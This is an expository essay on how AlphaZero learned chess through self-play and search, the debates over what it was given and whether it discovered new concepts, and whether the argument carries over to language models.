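Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times simulations have tried it, T is the sum of N over all moves in that position, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The table shows an invented position with three legal moves after nine simulations, with C set to 1.

| Move | P | Tries so far | Average value Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
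|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The next simulation tries the second move, although the network gave it only half the probability of the first. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more tries, so the network's initial probabilities matter less and less compared with the search results. Suppose the 800 simulations are divided 160, 560 and 80 among the three moves. Then π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), while p was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

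Suppose also that the network gave v = 0.1 and that the player went on to win, so z = 1. The value term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is

−(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 1.18

The policy term cannot fall below about 0.80, its value when p equals π. Its derivative with respect to each move's raw score is p − π, which is 0.4 for the first move, −0.4 for the second and 0 for the third. The arithmetic is the same as in the "Nairobi" example, except that the target is spread over several moves. A step of size 1 lowers the first move's score by 0.4 and raises the second's by the same amount. The new probabilities are 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, so the network now gives the highest probability to the second move, which no person recommended.

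The search preferred the second move because the network gave higher values to the positions that move led to. The network can learn from its own estimates, even though they are worthless at the start of training, because it also learns from the results of games, which the rules determine. From these results, it can learn that a position one move from checkmate is won. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions that the network judges correctly, so π improves for those earlier positions too. In this way, knowledge can spread backwards from the end of the game. In the paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", because π usually selects much stronger moves than p.

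### The scale of training and the matches with Stockfish

For chess, Silver and colleagues updated the network 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. Training took nine hours and 44 million games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. This speed came more from the hardware than from quick learning, because 5,000 of Google's chips were producing games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. By Chollet's standard, which takes into account how much experience a skill requires, AlphaZero was a very inefficient learner.

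In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, and drew 72. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with two draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero relied much more on choosing which positions to examine.

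Some chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, thought the match was unfair to Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its routines for spending more time on difficult positions. It ran on 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, which stores results for positions it has already examined. One gigabyte holds roughly 100 million entries, but Stockfish examined about 4 billion positions in a minute, at 70 million per second. It also played without its usual book of openings, and the version used was a year old.

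DeepMind answered many of these objections in the journal *Science* in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes for its hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. With draws counted as half a point, it scored 57%, compared with 64% in the first match. DeepMind also reported that AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. The smaller margin suggests that some of the criticism of the first match was justified, though the two matches differed in several ways. But the size of AlphaZero's advantage matters little to the question of whether it learned, because both programs were far stronger than any human and AlphaZero had started from random play.

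### What people supplied

AlphaZero was given no human games, opening book, endgame tables or piece values, not even that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Stockfish, by contrast, had hand-made features for piece values, king safety and pawn structure. Silver and colleagues still gave AlphaZero considerable help in other ways.

- **The rules.** The program could work out which moves were legal, what position followed from each and who had won. The search depended on this at every step.
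- **An encoding of the board.** For chess, the input was a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Most of them marked where each kind of piece stood in the latest eight positions, and others held such facts as the right to castle. The output had a place for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program set the probability of illegal ones to zero.
- **The search method.** The researchers wrote the tree search by hand. No part of training changed how it worked.
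- **A network design and its settings.** These included the arrangement of the layers, the size of the learning steps and the number of simulations. The researchers adjusted the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and they scored games that went on too long as draws in chess and shogi.

When the researchers replaced the grids for chess and shogi moves with a plain list, AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same final strength.

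### Marcus's argument about innate knowledge

DeepMind's papers describe the programs as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, thought this a serious overstatement. He wrote the cognition of an agent as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be almost nothing. The tree search in DeepMind's programs belongs under a, and the board and the rules belong under r. Marcus also pointed to the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector all over the board, so the network need not learn a pattern separately for each place where it might occur.

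Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements, but no rules or tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and failed, though he had no evidence of this. He argued that if the Atari system would have failed at Go, part of AlphaGo's strength came from what its designers had built in.

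He also thought that AlphaZero had more built-in knowledge of its game than any person, since nobody is born knowing the rules of Go. But a person who plays Go can adapt to a board of another size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game.

Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. No successful learner could be, because every learner needs an inductive bias. But AlphaZero had the same rules, search method and network design when it was playing randomly as it had nine hours later, so these cannot by themselves explain how well it played in the end. Nothing on the list is human chess strategy, so Marcus's argument gives little support to the view that AlphaZero mirrors human knowledge. It instead supports the conclusion that learning this much required a well-chosen starting point. Marcus himself considered his case against the blank slate stronger than his case that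 building in more would help AI generally.

LeCun took the opposite view in a debate with Marcus in October 2017. Marcus proposed ten things that AI systems might need to have built in, such as representations of objects and of causality, and LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. Marcus pointed out that LeCun was best known for his work on convolution, which builds an assumption into a network.

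DeepMind answered part of Marcus's case with a later program, MuZero, which it described in *Nature* in 2020. MuZero looked ahead using a model it had learned for predicting what mattered about future positions, instead of using the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and played Atari games very well. People still supplied the tree search, and MuZero received the list of legal moves in the current position and the results of its games. So a program can reach AlphaZero's level without rules for looking ahead, but MuZero does not show that it can do so without a built-in search.

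Another reply is that evolution is a kind of learning, so whatever people have innately was learned too. Marcus called this one of the weakest objections he had heard. He wrote that if "learning" covers all change over time, then rock formations are also a product of learning.

### Whether AlphaZero only mirrors its own games

AlphaZero's training data consisted of its own games, but mirroring those games would not have improved its play. Suppose DeepMind had removed the search and the game results, and had trained the network only to predict moves drawn from its own probabilities, p. The average target would then also be p, so the average rate of change of the loss with respect to each move's score would be p − p, which is zero. Apart from chance variation, the network would have kept playing at random for all 44 million games.

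AlphaZero improved because the search's move probabilities (π) and the game's result (z) differed from the network's own move probabilities (p) and predicted result (v). The difference came from the rules of the game, which determine what follows from a move and who has won. Bender's remark that a system would need magic to learn what its training data lack is true in a narrow sense of each separate update, because the network could learn only from the stored π and z. But the program had produced those data itself, and they contained better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The data became richer after each round without any human additions.

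If AlphaZero mirrors the rules of chess, as a critic could reply, then a world champion does too, and the word "mirror" no longer distinguishes copying from working something out.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaZero's skill extended beyond the games it played against itself. Silver and colleagues had it play 100 games against Stockfish from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and it won each set convincingly. Stockfish plays differently from AlphaZero, so many of the positions must have been new to AlphaZero. But they were still positions that arise in sensible chess, and AlphaZero had often played these openings in training. Stranger positions are a harder test, and people have since beaten strong Go programs with deliberately odd play.

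### Whether search does the work

Another objection is that AlphaZero plays well because of its search, which people wrote. Silver and colleagues used the same search throughout training and gave successive versions the same time per move when testing them, so AlphaZero's improvement from random play must have come from changes in the network's parameters. They also point out that earlier chess programs that used this kind of search without such a network were much weaker than programs like Stockfish.

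A more direct test removes the search from a trained program and lets the network choose moves by itself. When Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo, the network trained by reinforcement learning won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%.

Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The version trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But it was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which did use search. So the network had learned to play Go very well even without search, though the program needed both to reach the highest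 level.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison for chess. They had AlphaZero choose moves using only p or only v. With v, it compared the positions that each legal move leads to. They did the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method. The table also includes Stockfish 16 and their own network, which plays without search. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs and are not comparable with human ratings.

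| Program | Elo in the tournament | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, p only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, v only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, p only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, v only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

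With search, AlphaZero scored almost 500 points higher than the better of its two results without search. Choosing moves by v alone still solved 82% of the puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was correct. Human players also calculate ahead, and a grandmaster would be weaker too if they had to play the first move that came to mind.

The search also shaped the network during training, because the network was trained to match π, the move probabilities that the search produced. The moves the network plays without search therefore partly reflect what earlier searches found, compressed into parameters that also work in new positions. The objection is right that AlphaZero could not have taught itself this way without search. But AlphaZero improved because the network kept some of what the searches found, which would otherwise have been lost after each move.

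### The searchless chess network of 2024

People sometimes mention Ruoss and colleagues' network alongside AlphaZero, but it did not learn by playing against itself. Ruoss and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which a transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes this work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network rather than aiming for the greatest playing strength.

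The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because programs are better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes, because people resign lost games sooner, and because ratings among people and among programs may not be comparable.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and never complete one. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the network did not play entirely without search.

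The network learned by imitation, as in pretraining, but memorising cannot explain its play. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The network had learned something general about which positions are good. But it learned this from Stockfish, a stronger player, and Ruoss and colleagues thought that this kind of training was unlikely to produce a player much better than Stockfish. Some human knowledge also reached the network indirectly, because Stockfish 16 judges positions with its own network, which its developers trained on the estimates of an older version that used human rules of thumb.

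AlphaZero and Leela did not learn from an engine like Stockfish. In the tournament, Leela's v alone did better than the network that had learned from Stockfish, although Ruoss and colleagues warn that the two differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. For instance, Leela received the history of the game and their network did not.

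## Whether AlphaZero found ideas that human players did not have

Training gave AlphaZero moves and judgements that it did not have when it played at random, but human players may already have had the same ideas. A program that taught itself everything in a good chess textbook would have learned a great deal without finding anything new to a grandmaster.

### What "new" can mean

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who proves Pythagoras's theorem by herself is creative only in the psychological sense.

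An idea that nobody has had before may still be a new use of familiar concepts rather than a new concept. Chess players have known for centuries that giving up the queen can win a game, so a queen sacrifice in a position where no grandmaster would consider one is a new use of that knowledge. A new concept would help in many positions and would be hard to explain in terms that players already have. The distinction isn't sharp, because any description of a new concept has to use old words. The claim that every new text is a remix has the same problem, because whether a text counts as a remix depends on how large the reused pieces have to be.

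Boden also described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a striking metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within accepted rules, such as those of the sonnet. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. AlphaZero could not change the rules of chess, but a program can show that the principles players teach each other, such as bringing out the pieces early and keeping the king safe, have more exceptions than people thought. Whether that is exploratory or transformational depends on whether those principles count as rules.

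### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

The best-documented ideas in AlphaZero are ones people already had. It found the most popular human openings through self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that its network contained many human chess concepts and shows when they appeared during training. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was one of the researchers.

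The researchers used probing, which means training a simple classifier or formula on a network's internal activity to see whether that activity contains some piece of information. For every position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces thousands of numbers. Each probe was a weighted sum of these numbers, and the researchers chose the weights that best predicted a human concept, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. Some concepts came from the hand-made features of Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed 116 more. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others, without changing the network.

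Everything a probe predicts can be worked out from the board position, so a probe might predict well without using anything the network learned in training. To test this, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same probes to the raw input and to a network with random parameters. Those probes typically did much worse, which shows that training had made the information easier to extract, although no part of the loss rewarded the network for representing human concepts.

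The researchers repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in a training run of one million steps.

| Training steps | State of the network |
|---|---|
| 0 | All 20 possible first moves are about equally likely |
| 2,000 | Material (the pieces each side has) and space begin to influence the estimate of who will win |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of what it will know about material |
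| 25,000 to 60,000 | Popular human openings quickly become its main choices |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts become accurate, and king safety, threats and mobility start to matter much more |
| 128,000 | The values it places on pieces are close to those that chess books teach |

Kramnik studied games between successive versions before seeing the other results, and his comments fit the table. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, while the version from step 32,000, which won all 100 games between the two, valued them solidly. He thought later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

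However, AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits. AlphaZero started with twenty equally likely moves, which give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. By the end of training it was at 2.86 bits, about the same as for seven equally likely moves. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 have a figure of 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 1.87 bits. The researchers do not know why the two histories differ, and they point out that the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's games include its time as a beginner.

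Separate training runs also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, the Berlin defence and a pawn move. Two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin, and the other two gave almost as much to the pawn move. Many human experts thought the Berlin slightly worse for many years, until Kramnik began playing it at the highest level, and now consider the two equally good.

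These results suggest that notions like king safety belong to chess itself and not only to the human tradition of playing it. But a probe shows only a correlation, and a network may carry information it does not use. McGrath and colleagues found an example in Stockfish's score for "imbalance", which rates how well a side's combination of pieces works together. Probes could predict this score from the early layers, yet it had almost no influence on AlphaZero's estimate of who would win.

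A probe can also find only what researchers look for, so researchers testing for human concepts could not have discovered an idea that people lacked. Two results suggested that the network contained something beyond those concepts. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's formula for threats at first became easier to predict from the network and then harder. When the researchers searched for patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

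### Move 37

The most famous example of a machine finding something new in a board game comes from AlphaGo, not AlphaZero. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones. Go players traditionally avoided such a move so early because it lets the opponent take territory along the side. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

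AlphaGo could make that calculation because it had first trained to predict human moves, but its search selected a move that strong players would almost never choose. Move 37 is therefore evidence that training on human games did not restrict AlphaGo to human moves, though it doesn't show what a program can find without human examples.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is limited evidence of creativity, because most legal moves in a Go position are bad and strong players would almost never choose them. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both improbable and strong. People find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given a chance of 1 in 10,000.

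A machine that has learned very little can still astonish experts, so their astonishment is not reliable evidence of learning. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes how Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, found Deep Blue's play in one game in 1997 so sophisticated that he accused its maker, IBM, of cheating. Deep Blue relied on enormous calculating power and on chess knowledge supplied by its programmers.

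The philosopher Marta Halina used a stricter standard in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021). Comparative psychologists study whether animals can solve a new problem by working it out in advance rather than by trial and error. A crow that bends a wire to reach food, for example, might have imagined the result first. Halina argued that AlphaGo's tree search does something equivalent when it follows possible sequences of moves before playing one. But she also argued that AlphaGo lacks another part of creative problem solving, the ability to use knowledge from one area in another. A person can use an idea from warfare or business in a game of Go, while AlphaGo could draw only on its knowledge of Go.

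Both of Halina's points also apply to AlphaZero, since it used the same kind of search and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The second point does not affect whether AlphaZero's moves were new, because a specialist who knows only one subject can still discover something in it.

### AlphaZero's style of chess

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the chess writer Natasha Regan studied many of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). They wrote that AlphaZero often advances the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king, where it cramps the king's defences for the rest of the game. AlphaZero also gives up pawns, and sometimes pieces, without winning anything back soon, to make its own pieces more active or leave the opponent's pieces with nowhere to go.

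Strong players had used all these methods before. Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero's dynamic play was much like his own. AlphaZero's games added evidence about when the methods work. Players had treated a long-term sacrifice as a gamble, but AlphaZero made such sacrifices repeatedly against an opponent that rarely missed a tactical refutation. In Boden's terms this is exploratory creativity, and it produced a better estimate of the value of known ideas.

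Sadler and Regan's approach is also inherently limited, because experts who look through games might miss patterns they have no words for.

### Extracting concepts without human labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this limit by starting from the network rather than from human ideas. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can pick up and use to solve a task. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a vector, meaning a list of weights for the numbers in one layer of the network. The higher the weighted sum of those numbers, the more strongly the concept is present.

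To find ideas from late in training, they took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, which means that it would score about 61% against the other. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for the simplest vector v such that

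v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the layer's activity along the chosen line, z⁻ is its activity along a rejected line, and v·z is the weighted sum.

An invented layer with only three numbers shows the idea.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 |

The vector (1, 0, 0) selects the first number, which is higher along the chosen line at both steps. The second number is lower along the chosen line at step 1, and the third is lower at step 2, so neither would work by itself. In the real network, one of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers. They compared the chosen line with several rejected ones to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless vector. They also reversed the inequality for some concepts, because some plans are meant to prevent something rather than achieve it.

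This produced a great many vectors, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. Two filters removed most of them.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each vector could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector also separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used an earlier version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the prototypes' best moves. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest, and kept the vector only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors.

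To test for novelty, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity each set produced. They then tried to reconstruct each concept's vector from the main patterns in each set's activity. They kept a vector only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 out of every 1,000 passed both filters.

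After going through a small set of prototypes 50 times, the students that passed the first filter reached a level on their concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, they also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. Training on the prototypes evidently improved their chess in general, so not all of the gains reflect the particular concept.

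Schut and colleagues counted the independent patterns of activity that each set of games produced in AlphaZero's network, as evidence that there was something new to find. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the grandmasters' games produced 7,857. The board positions do not explain the difference, because the same count for the network's input was slightly higher for the human games.

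Both this count and the novelty filter compare AlphaZero with the games people have played, not with what they know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely use it, because opponents avoid the positions where it works. Both measures also rely on AlphaZero's network, which might be more sensitive to differences between its own games than between human ones. So a vector that passes the filter is only a candidate for an idea people lack, and the researchers needed people to test it.

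### The test on four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles took part. Each had to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

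| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues list the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 (44%) rather than 7 out of 15.

All four improved, but at the start they found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the positions, although they are among the best players in the world and had time to analyse. Their comments suggest that they were impressed as well as puzzled. They called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one move "not natural".

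The evidence that the grandmasters learned concepts is weaker. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice, so each score rests on 12 to 16 answers. Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 or 3% of the time. Schut and colleagues present the gain as more certain, reporting an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If each concept counts once, results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

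The players also worked on different puzzles before and after the lesson. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with so few puzzles the second set could well have been a little easier for some players by chance.

More seriously, Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group for the grandmasters, although they had one for the AI students. Anyone who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions knows that the answer is probably not the obvious move. They accept that this may explain part of the gain, but argue that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas anyway. A second group that studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games would have settled this question, if enough players of that strength had been available.

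The test used AlphaZero's choice as the answer key, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength. A grandmaster who chose a different but equally good move got no credit. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its choice is usually a good guide, but the players may have learned which moves it tends to choose as well as which moves are better. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so other researchers can check part of this by evaluating them with a different strong engine, but the program and its games remain DeepMind's property.

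Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. The study is good evidence that AlphaZero finds moves that top players miss and can appreciate once they see them, but only suggestive evidence that the players learned a general idea they could use elsewhere.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones

Schut and colleagues say that a machine can outplay people through sheer calculation, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people do not have. They exclude calculation and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". This definition is reasonable for teaching chess, since players benefit from either kind. But because the term covers both, finding superhuman knowledge in AlphaZero does not show that it had a new concept.

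One of their puzzles shows how hard the two are to separate. The grandmaster wanted to place a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance made up for the apparent waste of time because it left Black's king more exposed. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop (9 points for 6 in the usual count), a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. White gained no immediate attack from the sacrifice and went on developing pieces.

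Chess players know every element of this plan: provoking weaknesses, retreating bishops and sacrificing queens. But the combination was new to a world-class player, and its justification depended on a small detail several moves earlier. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a pawn sacrifice directly in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also write that the concepts they found often combine known ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

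The vector may represent a single idea that unites these positions. In that case, AlphaZero has a concept that people have no word for, and their failure to describe it is expected. Alternatively, the vector may group together various good moves that happen to produce similar activity in the network. The AI students' success with unseen prototypes supports the first interpretation, but their improvement on random positions weakens that support. A clear case would be a concept that grandmasters learned from examples, could recognise in new positions, and could not explain by combining older ideas.

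So far, the evidence that AlphaZero showed combinational and exploratory creativity is much stronger than the evidence that it formed new concepts. Both kinds of creativity still count as discovery. A chemist who finds that two familiar substances together cure a disease has discovered something.

### What human players did next

If programs like AlphaZero had found things that people lacked, human play should have changed once people could study them, and in Go it did. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better moves after AlphaGo's victories. They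 also departed from previously recorded play more often, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

According to Scientific American, Shin and colleagues examined whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They found that memorisation could not completely explain the improvement and was unlikely to explain the increase in new moves. Even pure copying would be evidence that the programs had found something new, because professionals who improve by copying a move must have gained something from it that their own tradition lacked.

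*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes two further studies that make it likely that AI caused the change, which the timing alone does not prove. In one, the quality of moves stayed about the same until a free program of this kind came out in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with young players gaining most. In the other, Korean players who had access to such a program improved, while players in the army, who did not have access, showed no significant improvement.

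One remaining weakness of the measurements is that the program used to rate the moves learned by a method like AlphaGo Zero's, so players who imitated such programs would look better almost by definition. But these programs beat every human, so it is hard to argue that playing more like them made people worse.

Magnus Carlsen, the world chess champion at the time, said in 2019 that AlphaZero, which he called his "hero", had made him a very different player in style. Bilalić and colleagues note that from 2018 he clearly began to favour active pieces over material and often made sacrifices for long-term advantages. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss. Yet when they compared his moves with Stockfish's, they found that his accuracy in those years was among his best but below his peak in the early 2010s.

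Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from chess games by the world's best players, juniors and seniors between 1985 and 2021. The best players had improved over those decades, but the researchers found no clear gain from the neural-network engines that appeared in the late 2010s.

Chess players may have had less to learn from DeepMind's programs than Go players did. Before AlphaZero, the best chess engines were already rated around 3,050, compared with around 2,850 for the best humans, and professionals had trained with such engines for years. In Go, the best program before DeepMind's was rated about 2,000, far below the top humans at nearly 4,000. DeepMind's programs then passed 5,000. Go players therefore first faced superhuman play in 2016, and much of it was new to them.

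AlphaZero may also have influenced chess players in ways that the method could not detect. Bilalić and colleagues excluded the first ten moves of every game, so they would have missed most changes in the openings. They also scored moves by how close they came to Stockfish's evaluation, so a grandmaster who switched from a cautious style to an equally accurate but more aggressive one, as Carlsen may have done, would get the same score as before.

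## Whether the AlphaZero argument carries over to language models

Some of the programs that Go professionals now study never trained on a human game, so what players learn from them did not come from other people. But people who cite AlphaZero in arguments about chatbots usually want to draw a conclusion about language models, which requires a further step. Their full argument has four statements.

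1. AlphaZero is a machine-learning system.
2. AlphaZero found strong play that was absent from human games.
3. Machine learning is therefore not confined to mirroring what people have produced.
4. Language models are also machine-learning systems, so they need not be confined to it either.

### What the argument establishes

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that all machine-learning systems only mirror their training data, and AlphaZero is one if some of its strong moves were missing from human play. The evidence for this is good. The evidence that AlphaZero formed new concepts is weaker, but the argument does not depend on it.

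AlphaZero shows that a machine-learning system can do more than mirror its training data, so language models might too, but it doesn't show that they do. AlphaZero made its own training data, which improved as it did, and the rules gave every game an exact score. A language model has neither advantage during pretraining. People wrote most of its text before training began, and the loss rewards matching that text whether or not it is right. AlphaZero therefore removes one reason for thinking that language models only mirror their data, that no machine-learning system could do anything else, but there might still be other good reasons.

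In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use AlphaGo Zero to answer the objection that AlphaGo was only copying people, but they accept that Go is much simpler than physics or engineering. They claim there is no theoretical basis for expecting a system that can learn the patterns behind engineering to be limited to the human versions of them. They add that this does not show that language models in particular will learn those patterns well enough to automate science.

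AlphaZero is also not evidence against the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, which discussed language models and did not mention game programs. Evidence on whether language models go beyond human text has to come from their own training and results.

### Imitation that beats its teachers

A network trained to predict human moves can sometimes play better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 on the website Lichess, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None was given the rules or a picture of the board. The first two models both reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player in their training data, but the third did not outperform the players in its data.

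The gain depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance there is in a model's choices. If a model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ a program picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and near 0 the program almost always picks the most probable option.

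Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise always play the same bad move, a different one for each player. In their combined games, the best move appears 40% of the time and each bad move 20%. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and near 0 almost always. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which individual errors cancel out. They also proved that in their idealised setting, an imitator at a temperature of 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its average score is the average of theirs.

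A majority vote fails when people share a mistake. If the three players had all favoured the same bad move, it would have appeared in 60% of the games, and lowering the temperature would have made the imitator play it every time. Lowering the temperature also suppresses rare moves, good or bad, so it would make a network that only imitated people even less likely to play a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

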